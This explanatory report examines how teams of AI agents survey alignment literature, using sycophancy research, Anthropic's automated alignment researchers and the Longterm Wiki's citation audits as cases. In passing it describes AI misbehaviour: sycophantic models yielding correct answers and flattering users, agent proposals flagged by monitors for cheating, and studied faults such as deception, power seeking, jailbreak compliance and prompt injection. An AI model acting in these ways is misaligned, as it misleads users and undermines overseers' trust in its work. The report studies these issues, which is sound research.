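# Teams of AI agents for AI safety literature research, and which of their outputs can be trusted

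## What an agent team does with the alignment literature, and what trusting it means

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers now hand part of their reading to language models, often to several at once. An agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop, searching, reading the results and choosing its next action until it finishes. An agent team is a group of agents with separate instructions or contexts that pass work to one another, and each agent's share of the work is its role. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) similarly counts a system as an autonomous research agent if the system, not a person, selects the next action within at least one stage of research, so a chatbot that a person steers at every step does not qualify.

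In January 2025 the forum post *Building AI Research Fleets* predicted that research would shift to fleets of specialised agents, some reviewing literature and others proving theorems or running experiments, and that every human researcher would become a kind of middle manager. The post also warned of "AI slop", since much AI output at the time was bad and possibly harmful.

### One question and its way through a team

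Suppose a researcher asks a team of AI agents what is known about reducing sycophancy in language models. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adapt its answers to please the user, even when this makes them wrong. In a common test, the model answers a question correctly and the user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" A sycophantic model then gives up its correct answer. The team described below is invented, but it is of a common type, and the papers it finds are real. Real systems merge some of its roles and assign several agents to others.

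The orchestrator is the agent or program that divides the task among the other agents and combines their results. It might send out separate sub-questions about training methods, methods that work on a finished model and measurement. How it divides the task affects what the team finds. The related-work section of *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes two approaches. One fine-tunes a model on generated questions and answers that separate the truth from the user's opinion. The other looks for signs of sycophancy inside a reward model, the model that scores answers, and uses the score corrected for sycophancy to pick the best of several sampled answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) divides the literature into measurement, preference data, the design of the judge and the personal context a model has about its user. An orchestrator that copied the first paper's division would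 not send an agent to look for work on personalisation.

Searchers run the queries and fetch documents. Search grounding means the team bases its claims on documents it retrieved during the task instead of on what a model retains from training. Grounding helps only when the search finds the relevant documents, and a search for "sycophancy" misses some papers that use other terms. For example, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point to a preprint by Lim and Lee that replaced the term with "agreeableness bias" between its August and October 2024 versions.

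Readers then extract findings from the documents, and a good note records much more than the headline result. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured a yielding rate and an updating rate in four small models with publicly available weights. The yielding rate is the share of initially correct answers that turn wrong after the user pushes back without giving a reason. The updating rate is the share of initially wrong answers that turn right after the model receives real evidence. Before any treatment, the average yielding rate ranged from 17.1% for Qwen3-8B to 73.6% for Llama-3.2-3B. A reader that recorded only the yielding rate would miss the point of the paper. Notes should also include smaller details, such as the wording of prompts. *SWAY* (2026) tests an instruction not to be sycophantic that also requires a bare yes or no, so any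 result concerns one-word answers.

The writer turns the notes into prose, much of which restates single papers. Researchers most want syntheses, which are statements that combine several sources and that no single source contains. For example, the writer might state in a first draft that developers can reduce sycophancy both by training a model and by steering a finished one.

A critic, an agent whose role is to find faults in another agent's output, can rightly object here that methods for reducing sycophancy sometimes also make the model stubborn. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure. On EX-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the yielding rate fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the updating rate also fell, by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 when it came as the user's own claim. Steering has a similar problem. *Playing Devil's Advocate*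 reports that the standard steering method fails to maintain accuracy when the user is right, while steering a model towards sceptical personas does maintain it. The writer has to revise its claim to include the critic's objection.

The reliability of a clean verdict from the critic depends on what the critic did. Ding and colleagues caution that self-critique and search do not by themselves guarantee an independent check of a claim or a citation. A critic that runs on the same model as the writer may also miss the same errors. Some teams therefore use a critic from another provider (a company that trains and serves models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google) in the hope that it makes different errors.

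The last step is human review, which here means that someone opens the sources or knows the field well enough to judge the claims. Someone who only reads the finished report and finds it plausible has reviewed the writing but not the claims.

Splitting the work among agents helps because a model can take in a limited amount of text at once, its context, and a few dozen papers with their appendices use up much of it. Several searchers can also follow different leads at the same time, and a critic that receives the draft without the reasoning behind it can test the draft on its merits. The drawback is that the writer works from notes. If the agent reading a paper leaves out a qualifier such as "on EX-FEVER" or "in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters", no later agent will restore it unless it returns to the paper.

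### Four questions about the output

A researcher who receives the team's report can ask four questions, each harder to answer than the last: whether each source exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, whether the selection of sources is representative, and whether the overall conclusion follows.

The easiest thing to check about a citation is whether the cited work exists. Ding and colleagues list hallucinated citations among the ways in which a machine-written manuscript can fail. A program can settle most cases by looking up the title and authors in a database, without analyzing the paper itself. If the program also required the year to match, it could reject a real paper, because citations of the same work sometimes give different years. For example, Batzner and colleagues date the paper by Wei and colleagues on synthetic data and sycophancy to 2023, while *A Few Bad Neurons*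 dates it to 2024.

To check citation support, somebody has to read the source and see whether it backs the sentence. Take the sentence "training a model to resist pressure makes it worse at using evidence", with Ma and colleagues as the source. The paper exists, and its EX-FEVER figures fit the sentence. But on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure entities, the same training of the same model cut yielding to pressure by 41.9 points and *raised* updating on evidence by at least 9.6. For Qwen3-8B, the training increased yielding on all four datasets. Ma and colleagues write that the methods "often" meet a trade-off, and their results support that qualified claim. A checker needs the full table of results to see that the unqualified sentence is too strong.

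A report can pass both of these tests on every line and still mislead because of the papers it leaves out. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 papers by the behaviour they study, with some papers in more than one group. Forty-four deal with models that openly agree with a user's checkable error. Five deal with models that soften or withhold criticism to keep the user comfortable, and one with models that quietly lower their standards in deference to the user. A team that read only the first twenty papers it found would probably describe agreement with factual errors accurately but present it as sycophancy as a whole.

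The choice of benchmark can matter even more. In a comparison by Ye and colleagues, Gemini is the most sycophantic of the models tested on SycEval, which measures whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures whether a model validates users too readily when they ask for personal advice. A team whose search found only one of these benchmarks would report its ranking and cite it correctly. To notice the omission, a checker would need to know what other work exists, and there is no complete list of it. Ye and colleagues say their own review is not exhaustive, and they included only papers that use the word "sycophancy".

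Suppose that the sources exist, support their sentences and represent the field fairly. The report finds that several methods make models agree with false claims less often, and it concludes that these methods make models less sycophantic. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that conclusion. For each of several behaviours, the researchers averaged a model's internal activations over examples that show the behaviour, subtracted the average over examples that do not, and added a multiple of the difference back in while the model ran. Amplifying agreement with false claims in this way hardly changed the rate of exaggerated praise, and amplifying the praise hardly changed the rate of agreement. A developer might therefore stop a model from agreeing with errors without reducing its flattery.

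A checker would find every citation in that report accurate, but the report uses evidence about "sycophancy" in a narrow sense to support a conclusion about it in a broad sense. The checker has to understand the subject to catch this mistake, because there is no single document to compare the inference against.

### What is particular to the alignment literature

Alignment adds its own difficulties to those of reviewing literature in any field, and the first is where the work appears. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, a systematic review done by hand, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Web of Science and Scopus, two indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research, and closed the search on 1 November 2023. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following references outward from 11 influential papers, then kept 383 after screening. They name as a limitation that they excluded most preprints,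 although preprint servers are often the first outlet for safety research. They also left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which they describe as central platforms for certain communities.

Such rules can miss early work on a method that later becomes standard, as the history of steering shows. In the summer of 2023, a trainee in a research mentoring programme published *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* as a forum post. The trainee derived a "sycophancy vector" from 5,000 pairs of texts and subtracted it from the activations of llama-2-7b, which then did better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. That December, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) set out the general method in a preprint, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Evan Hubinger, the mentor for the forum post, was a co-author. *Playing Devil's Advocate*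 now treats the method as standard. The search by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would have excluded the post because of where it appeared, and the preprint came out a month too late to be included.

Including forum posts creates the opposite problem. The 2023 post reports results from one base model, before any training on human feedback, and the effect was weaker on the author's own sycophancy questions than on TruthfulQA. A team has to cite such a post as an early result that no journal reviewed.

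Blog posts from AI labs are even harder to weigh. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o that April made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its standard evaluations had generally looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The post is some of the best evidence on how sycophancy gets into a deployed product, but it is a company's early account of its own mistake, and outsiders cannot check it against the training data. A review should include it but give it less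 weight than a controlled experiment.

Papers can also use the same word for different things. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed about what it is. Most recognised flattery and deference to a user's opinions as sycophantic, but they split over softened feedback and a warm tone. Batzner and colleagues found five different ways of measuring sycophancy, and none of the studies they reviewed examined how people perceive it. A writer agent could therefore treat two papers as agreeing because both report a fall in "sycophancy", when they measured different things. Claims that seem to conflict can also both be true. OpenAI reported changes to GPT-5 meant to reduce sycophancy, and Ye and colleagues cite ELEPHANT results in which GPT-5 remains substantially sycophantic when people ask it for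 advice.

Finally, few questions in the field have an agreed answer. In formal mathematics, a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, accepts or rejects what an agent produces. Ding and colleagues treat this as the purest case of trustworthy automated research. Alignment has few comparable checks. Even within sycophancy, a team would have to make sense of two findings that seem to conflict. Ma and colleagues report that the neurons and attention heads behind yielding to pressure overlap substantially with those behind updating on evidence. Vennemeyer and colleagues report that agreeing with a false claim and agreeing with a true one look almost identical in the model's early layers (a cosine similarity of about 0.99) but are nearly unrelated by layer 25 (about 0.07), and that a researcher can steer each without much effect on the other. Both groups tested Llama-3.1-8B.

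The two findings may be compatible. Correcting an answer after reading a reference note is a different behaviour from echoing a user who happens to be right, and the groups used different methods to locate the behaviours. But this is a judgement that a specialist could reasonably dispute, so nobody can grade the team's paragraph by comparing it with a known correct one. Some larger questions in alignment are harder still to supervise, because even experts cannot reliably tell a good answer from a bad one. So there are few direct tests of agent teams on alignment literature, and much of the evidence on their accuracy comes from fields where answers are easier to score.

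## Anthropic's librarian agents: a literature survey written for other agents

A few alignment problems can be scored, so an agent team working on one can test what it has read. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme in August, describes such a team. The team looks for training methods that reduce a known fault in a small language model. The study covers ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Before any experiments begin, four agents called librarians survey the literature for the five agents that will run them.

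### How the librarians build the survey

The librarians run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and search in parallel, each in a subarea the designers chose in advance. One reads about general methods of safety training, such as preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers), activation steering and unlearning. Another reads about methods for the particular fault, along with its standard papers, datasets and benchmarks. A third studies why the fault arises during training and how researchers measure it, including the known weaknesses of the usual metrics. The fourth covers recent work in neighbouring areas.

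Assigning one agent to measurement suits this literature because an agent that reads only about training methods is unlikely to notice when benchmarks disagree, as the two sycophancy benchmarks did about Gemini.

A librarian searches the web, reads the papers it finds and writes one entry per method into a shared survey. Chen and colleagues call an entry "a short reproduction guide rather than a citation". It gives the method's name and category, the problem and the idea behind the solution, and the conditions under which the method should or should not help. It also gives the training objective, the design choices that matter and an ordered recipe with the settings needed to repeat the work. Each librarian reads the existing survey before adding to it, to avoid duplicates.

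The five researcher agents run on Claude Opus 4.8. They work on the same fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stop improving. For each attempt, an agent starts a fresh session with a file of notes on what it has already tried. It reads the survey and a leaderboard of the team's results, searches the web again, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its first choice as a "mini-paper" with at least five references. A monitoring agent reads the code, and if it approves, the researcher trains the target model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the result goes to a forum that all five researchers can read. Monitors flagged 2.4% of the 1,601 proposed methods for cheating, and none of the flagged methods is among the study's best reported methods.

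Researchers can add entries to the survey at any point, so it grows in response to problems in the experiments that the librarians could not have foreseen.

### One entry compared with its sources

Chen and colleagues print an abridged entry that a researcher agent, rather than a librarian, added during a run on sycophancy. It covers catastrophic forgetting, the loss of general abilities when further training changes a model too much. The proposed remedy is on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's outputs by training on text the student has just generated instead of a fixed set of examples.

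The recipe uses a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher and trains another copy, the student. The researcher writes pairs of prompts, one plain and one in which the user applies pressure. The student answers the pressured prompt. The teacher is given the plain prompt and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in the student's answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Some pairs are plain on both sides, to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour. The agent gives the settings down to the learning rate. It recommends a larger share of plain pairs when a model of about 2 billion parameters is close to failing the tests of general ability.

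The recipe is clear enough to try, but the agent's summary overstates the literature. The agent cited two works as showing that on-policy distillation, with a teacher close to the original model, prevents forgetting far better than ordinary supervised fine-tuning. One of them, *Retaining by Doing* (2025), compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and attributes the difference in forgetting mainly to on-policy data. A variant trained only on text from the initial model forgot severely, but regenerating the text at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting. These results support the "on-policy" part of the agent's claim but are not evidence about which teacher to use.

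The other work, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), does use on-policy distillation, but it gives the teacher extra material. In a test on acquiring new knowledge, the student reached 89% accuracy when the teacher was given both an article and a worked answer, compared with 75% when the teacher was given only the article. In the agent's recipe, the teacher gets no worked answer, only a prompt with the pressure removed. A later paper, *iSDFT* (2026), also describes the original method as a "maximum-plasticity choice" because it pulls the student all the way towards the teacher that has seen the demonstration. That fits poorly with a summary that presents the teacher as an anchor to the original model.

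The agent's remark on the mathematics is better supported. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it has two directions. Forward KL averages over samples from the target distribution, and reverse KL averages over samples from the model being trained. The agent wrote that reverse KL leads to less forgetting. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same distinction to explain the result in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

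Both papers exist and are relevant, but the summary combines them and goes further than either. A third source in the entry, a Thinking Machines Lab post about on-policy distillation, may supply some of the missing support, and the abridged version may omit a qualification. Even so, a person who copied the summary into a literature review would probably have to correct it. A researcher agent looking only for something to try can use the recipe as it stands.

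### What an experiment can correct

If a survey entry recommends a method that does not work, a researcher agent tries it once and gets a low score. The other agents see the score on the forum and can try something else, so nobody has to reread the paper to find out that the recommendation was bad.

The score is the share of "safety headroom" a method closes, meaning how much of the distance between the untrained model and a perfect result it covers. For one benchmark,

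headroom closed = (trained score − untrained score) / (perfect score − untrained score).

A perfect score is 1, so a model that improves from 0.60 to 0.70 has closed a quarter of its headroom. The overall score is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, and it drops to zero if any of them fails to improve. In the main sycophancy run, the best method closed 67.7% of the headroom on a benchmark about feedback and 33.3% on one taken from ELEPHANT, but its overall score was 26.4% because the geometric mean weights the weakest result heavily. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best results for the ten faults range from 26% to 96%.

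A method can work even when the agent has cited its source incorrectly, so a good score does not show that the agent described the literature correctly. The mini-paper for the best method against deception, which closed 82% of the headroom, cites "Behavioural Consistency Training" by Chua and Evans, 2025. The preprint number it gives belongs to a 2024 paper, which a human researcher's proposal against deception cites as bias-augmented consistency training by Chua and colleagues. A program that looked up the agent's citation by title and authors might report it as fabricated, although the work exists. The monitor compares each mini-paper with its code, and a wrong title does not affect training, so no step in the system would catch this error. We cannot estimate an error rate from one mistake in one mini-paper.

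Experiments also cannot reveal a useful paper that the librarians missed. An entry that wrongly dismisses a good method may also go uncorrected, since it gives the researchers a reason not to run the test that would prove it wrong.

A bad method can pass a weak test. In one trial, a team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it processes, and saw its score on only one benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the headroom there. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed only 2.0% on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). To guard against this, the main runs use several benchmarks, a hidden benchmark that the agents never see, and Petri, an automated audit in which a model invents conversations to provoke the fault and a judge rates the worst behaviour. On the hidden benchmark, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat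 the untrained model for all ten faults.

The tests of general ability are less sensitive. The system rejects a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lies entirely below the original model's on a test of knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following. With the number of questions used, a method passes if it lowers scores by less than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for the best method on all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12.0 points on five of them. If the distillation entry is wrong that plain pairs protect general abilities, a researcher who follows it could train a model that scores ten points lower and still passes.

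These checks exist only because the faults have benchmarks. Chen and colleagues contrast these faults with scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people struggle to judge) and with getting a model to reveal what it knows. They limit their claims to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and cite *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) on the risk of undetected errors elsewhere. The blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, makes the bolder claim that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper's phrase, "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", is more accurate, because people chose the benchmarks and language models grade some of the answers.

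### Did the survey help?

Chen and colleagues ran an ablation on sycophancy with Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. They removed parts of the system and compared the best acceptable score among the first 150 scored methods.

| What the team had | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Forum, survey and internet | 23.3% |
| Survey and internet, no forum | 17.1% |
| Forum and a survey written beforehand, no internet | 29.4% |
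| Forum only | 20.7% |

Removing the forum lowered the full system's score from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing only internet access did not detectably lower the score, and the team without it scored higher, at 29.4%. Removing the survey as well lowered that to 20.7%, only 2.6 points below the full system.

These figures prove very little, because each comes from a single run. When the researchers repeated a condition, the scores varied by more than the gaps between conditions. The team that lost internet access finished 6.1 points above the full system, and the team that lost the forum finished 6.2 points below it. If the first difference is chance, the second could easily be chance too. Chen and colleagues call the ordering suggestive and say that separating the effects of the parts would take many more runs.

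The team without a survey could still draw on the literature, since Claude Opus 4.8 had presumably been trained on many of the standard papers and could propose their methods from memory. The ablation therefore tests what a written survey adds to that memory. It does not test whether the survey is accurate, because a misleading summary with a good recipe would raise the score as much as a correct one.

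### Good judgement or narrow reading

For each fault, the agents mostly proposed one training method, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the influence of the dominant literature. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on the synthetic-data work by Wei and colleagues. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one without training a separate reward model.

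There is some variety within the 98%. Wei and colleagues generated prompts from templates, and the agents changed the procedure by taking the answers from the target model itself. In the main sycophancy run, 74% of the methods also used activation steering, usually to make the teacher less sycophantic before the student learned from it. The agents therefore combined published ideas but seldom tried methods outside the family they started with.

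There is some evidence that the family was a good one. In separate sycophancy runs, Chen and colleagues restricted the methods agents could use. Agents that could construct their own data but train only with plain supervised fine-tuning reached 4.5%. This rose to 18.7% when they could also add a KL term that keeps the student close to a frozen copy of the model, which is a form of self-distillation. Agents with no restriction reached 26.4%. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents also switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation once it scored better. But the restricted runs compare self-distillation with a simpler standard method, so they don't show whether a less familiar method would have done better.

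To test that, Chen and colleagues added a novelty judge to runs on sycophancy and power seeking. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5 with web search, rated from 1 to 100 how surprising a proposed method was given the literature, and the system allowed training only for methods that scored above 60. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The human researchers' ideas scored 36 and 41, respectively.

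For power seeking, the novel method matched the usual one on the benchmarks and was far safer in the Petri audit. The agents' preference for DPO had apparently kept them from a better method, and the benchmark scores did not reveal this. For sycophancy, the novel method beat the usual one on the benchmarks but did worse in the audit, where it was barely better than no training. With only two faults and one such run for each, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that staying with the dominant literature was reasonable for sycophancy and too narrow for power seeking.

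The survey may not be the main cause of the narrowness. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues compared teams that started with no human idea, with one idea shared by all five agents, and with five different ideas, running each kind of team seven times. The teams with five ideas explored more widely at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and all three kinds ended up with similar methods and scores. The agents read each other's results and copy from the leaderboard, so they converge whatever they read at the start.

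The 98% agreement on self-distillation is much weaker evidence in its favor than the same agreement among researchers working separately would be, because the proposals came from copies of a single model that shared a survey and a forum. The librarians, monitors and Petri's judge are also Claude models, and may share some of the proposing agents' blind spots.

### Starting points and workflows in an earlier team

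Earlier in 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) had found that different starting points did help. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. Their score was the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means no improvement on the weak teacher and 1 means matching a strong model trained on correct labels. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 on a dataset of chat preferences within five days. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

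Wen and colleagues compared nine agents that each received a different research direction with nine that received none. The agents with directions improved faster and finished higher. The agents without directions soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels.

This seems to conflict with the later jailbreak experiment, where five different human ideas made no difference. The kind of guidance may explain the conflict. Wen and colleagues gave their agents loosely worded directions and let them work out the details. When they had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, performance was much worse, partly because the pool leaned towards self-training. The human ideas in the jailbreak experiment were detailed proposals, and the agents were free to abandon them. The tasks also differed, and Wen and colleagues compared one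 team of each kind, against seven in the jailbreak experiment. Giving searchers in a literature team different broad questions is probably worth trying, but neither study tested that directly.

Wen and colleagues also found that agents did worse with a fixed workflow than without one. Agents that had to propose, plan, code, test and train in a set order rushed into full experiments, while agents free to choose ran a small test of the main assumption first. This finding comes from development logs, and they say they did not validate it at full scale. Their notes on sharing results are more relevant to the survey. Agents that queried a remote store of findings mostly searched by keyword. Putting a full copy of the findings in each agent's workspace worked best, because an agent could come across something it would not have known to search for.

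One of their agents' leading ideas transferred to both mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried a different idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise. A survey entry for that idea would need to record this result next to its high score on the original dataset.

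The later system is more rigid. Its librarians always read first, and its researchers repeat the same sequence of reading, proposing and training. Chen and colleagues' ablation removed the survey, the internet and the forum but kept that sequence, so it is unclear whether the agents would do better if they decided when to go back to the literature.

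## Longterm Wiki: an AI-written encyclopedia of AI safety and its citation checks

Longterm Wiki is an online encyclopedia of AI safety written entirely by language models. A mistake in the librarians' survey usually leads to one failed experiment, but an encyclopedia has no experiments to expose its mistakes, so a reader who doubts a sentence has to follow its citation. The wiki also publishes automated checks of its own citations, though the citation accuracy in these checks depends heavily on how one counts.

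Ozzie Gooen runs the project at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a nonprofit that builds tools for forecasting and estimation. He relies mostly on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A basic page costs about $3 to $6 and a better one perhaps $10 to $30. When he introduced the wiki, he called it early and experimental and warned that Claude estimates many of its percentages and letter grades, so a number without a citation may well be Claude's guess.

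Gooen wants the wiki to represent roughly the median opinion among longtermists (people who give great weight to the long-run future), with a focus on AI. Readers therefore can't assume that its choice of sources is neutral, and none of the checks described below test that choice. This matters because the wiki is meant to help funders, researchers and policymakers decide where the next dollar or hour of research should go, according to its *About This Wiki*. When that description was written, the wiki had about 550 pages, including some 80 analytical models with causal diagrams.

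### How the pipeline writes and grades a page

Longterm Wiki's *System Architecture* describes nine steps, in a fixed order, for creating a page. The pipeline collects some standard links, then sends the topic to Perplexity, an AI search service, which researches it for about 10 cents and returns the web addresses of its sources. The pipeline records these addresses in a database, downloads the pages, and does a second round of research with a tool called Scry. Then a model, presumably Claude, writes the page. The pipeline next compares quotations with the downloaded text to catch invented ones before publication. It repeats automatic repairs until the website builds without errors, then grades the page.

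Pages in higher price tiers go through more of these steps. The cheapest tier, at $2 to $3, skips the downloading, so the pipeline has no source text to compare the quotations with. The standard tier, at $4 to $6, includes downloading and verification, and the premium tier, at $8 to $12, adds deeper research and a review. Gooen's figure of $3 to $6 for a basic page overlaps the two lower tiers, so a reader cannot tell from that price whether the page was checked against its sources.

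The repair loop mostly deals with formatting. Longterm Wiki has more than 20 validation rules, and the ones named in its documentation check, for example, whether dollar signs display properly, diagrams have valid syntax and internal links work. A page can pass all of these checks and still misdescribe the papers it cites.

Each page's content gets a score from 0 to 10 on each of six dimensions (focus, novelty, rigour, completeness, concreteness and actionability), and the pipeline combines these into a quality score out of 100. The scale is meant to be harsh, with 7 or more on any dimension counting as exceptional. The page on deceptive alignment (a model that behaves well in training while pursuing other goals) scored 75, and the page on government AI safety institutes scored 69. Only rigour concerns evidence, so a page that is well focused and useful to a funder could get a respectable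 total despite weak citations.

The wiki forbids setting quality scores by hand, which prevents contributors from inflating the scores of their own pages. It also means that an alignment researcher who finds a serious error in a page cannot lower its score directly. She would have to correct the page or get the grader to lower the score.

### The citation audit

A separate process checks citations on finished pages. For each footnote, a model compares the wiki's claim with the source and returns a verdict, a confidence level and a short note. The model used on one page from April 2026 was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model from Anthropic. The probable writer is also an Anthropic model, so the two may tend to make errors on the same items.

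The audit that the project exported on 12 June 2026 lists 4,935 citations, of which the checker had examined 3,490.

| Verdict | Citations | Share of those checked |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1,990 | 57.0% |
| Minor issues | 918 | 26.3% |
| Inaccurate | 284 | 8.1% |
| Unsupported | 234 | 6.7% |
| Not verifiable | 64 | 1.8% |

The wiki's headline citation accuracy is 83%. Of 3,490 citations, this counts the 1,990 that the checker found accurate and another 918 with minor issues. Without those 918, the figure is 57%.

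Both percentages exclude the 1,445 citations, 29% of the total, that the checker had not examined.

| What counts as a success | Out of checked citations | Out of all citations |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate only | 57% | 40% |
| Accurate or minor issues | 83% | 59% |

The right-hand column is a lower bound, because it counts every unchecked citation as a failure. If all 1,445 were accurate, the strict figure would rise to 70% and the lenient one to 88%. If the checker chose citations at random, the true values would probably be close to those for the checked citations. If it skipped sources that were hard to download, such as papers behind a paywall, the unchecked citations could be quite different.

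Even by the lenient count, the checker marked 518 citations, about 15% of those checked, as inaccurate or unsupported. That is a lot for a reference work. If each citation independently had a 15% chance of being bad, a page with ten citations would have an 80% chance of containing at least one bad one. Errors probably cluster on certain pages, so some pages will have far fewer bad citations than this and others far more.

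The percentages also exclude statements without a footnote, including the numbers Gooen warned about, which are Claude's uncited guesses. If an editor deleted the footnote from an unsupported sentence but kept the sentence, the audit's results would improve.

### What counts as a minor issue

Whether 57% or 83% is closer to the truth depends on what is wrong with the 918 citations that make up the difference. Some individual checks use the verdict "partial", which probably corresponds to "minor issues" in the audit. Six partial verdicts from 3 April 2026 concern footnotes on a page about reducing hallucinations in AI-written wikis. Six footnotes from one page are too few to estimate a rate, but they range from trivial complaints to serious errors.

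The most serious case is footnote 3 of Longterm Wiki's *Reducing Hallucinations in AI-Generated Wiki Content*. The wiki claimed that GPT-4 hallucinates about 3% of the time according to recent benchmarks, but the source gives no such rate. It reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 is 40% more likely than its predecessor to produce factual responses. The source does support the second half of the sentence, that chatbots hallucinate 3 to 27% of the time when summarising documents, and attributes this estimate to the startup Vectara. A verdict of "partial" is therefore defensible, but a reader looking for GPT-4's hallucination rate would come away with a number that isn't in the source. If this counts as a minor issue, the 83% includes it as a success.

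Footnote 5 has a subtler fault. The wiki gave a hallucination rate of 2 to 18% for systems that retrieve documents from reliable sources before answering. The numbers are right, but they come from one study of particular chatbots, and the source did not claim that they held for such systems in general. The earlier sentence about Ma and colleagues' sycophancy results was too broad in a similar way. The model detected the problem here, which a person could do only by knowing what the study tested.

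Two other footnotes apparently rest on the same company article, which called twenty chunks of retrieved text the "magic number" for the company's query-answering chatbot. At footnote 35, the wiki described this as a finding from "research on production query bots" that twenty chunks was optimal after iterative testing, but the article mentions iterative testing only for writing prompts. At footnote 58, the wiki presented the finding as practical validation of academic research, but the article doesn't mention any academic research. A reader could count one company's remark about its own product as two pieces of evidence, and a check that examines each footnote separately cannot reveal this.

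The note on footnote 58 also includes complaints that hardly matter. The checker objected that the wiki attributed the article to the company, Tredence, when an employee wrote it, and that the wiki gave the years as 2024–2025 when the article dates from October 2024. If many of the 918 minor issues are of this kind, the 57% figure is too harsh.

The checker found that footnote 40's ID number for PubMed, a database of medical papers, did not match the cited study. The study does support the claim of a significant reduction in hallucinations, but a reader who relied on the reference might not find it. The wrong title in the deception mini-paper by Chen and colleagues' agents could cause the same problem.

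The checker can also contradict itself. In a single sentence of its note on footnote 25, it wrote both that the source doesn't mention GPT-4 making 40% fewer factual errors after training on human feedback and that it does mention this. The checker gave this verdict 85% confidence, the same as for footnotes 3 and 40.

### How 70% of records became 95% accuracy

The wiki also keeps structured database records, such as an organisation's revenue, a person's employer or a report's title. These are usually simpler to check than claims about research. In one copy of Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, which lists checks from 26 March 2026, the checker had confirmed 8,618 of 12,302 records (70%), found issues with 2,454 and been unable to verify 1,230. The same page reported an accuracy rate of 95%.

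The page gives its formula, and the numbers fit:

accuracy rate = confirmed / (confirmed + contradicted + outdated) = 8,618 / (8,618 + 384 + 23) = 95%.

Only 407 of the 2,454 records with issues were contradicted or outdated. The other 2,047 were presumably partial matches. The formula excludes these and the 1,230 records that the checker could not verify, for a total of 3,277, more than a quarter of all records.

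There is a case for leaving out records that nobody can verify, since a dead link does not make a fact false. The rate then measures only how often the checker's clear verdicts support the wiki. But readers who see "95% accuracy" are likely to take it as the chance that a record is right, which the check does not establish. Leaving out the partial matches is harder to defend, because in those cases the checker read a source and found something wrong or missing.

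The project's two headline accuracy figures, 83% for citations and 95% for records, also treat doubtful cases differently. The citation figure counts minor issues as successes, while the record figure excludes partial matches entirely. Under the citation rule, the records' accuracy would be 87%, which reduces their lead from 12 points to 4. Under the record rule, with "inaccurate" standing in for "contradicted", the citations' accuracy would be 1,990 / (1,990 + 284), or 88%, compared with 95% for the records. But if only confirmed items count as successes, the records lead by 70% to 57%.

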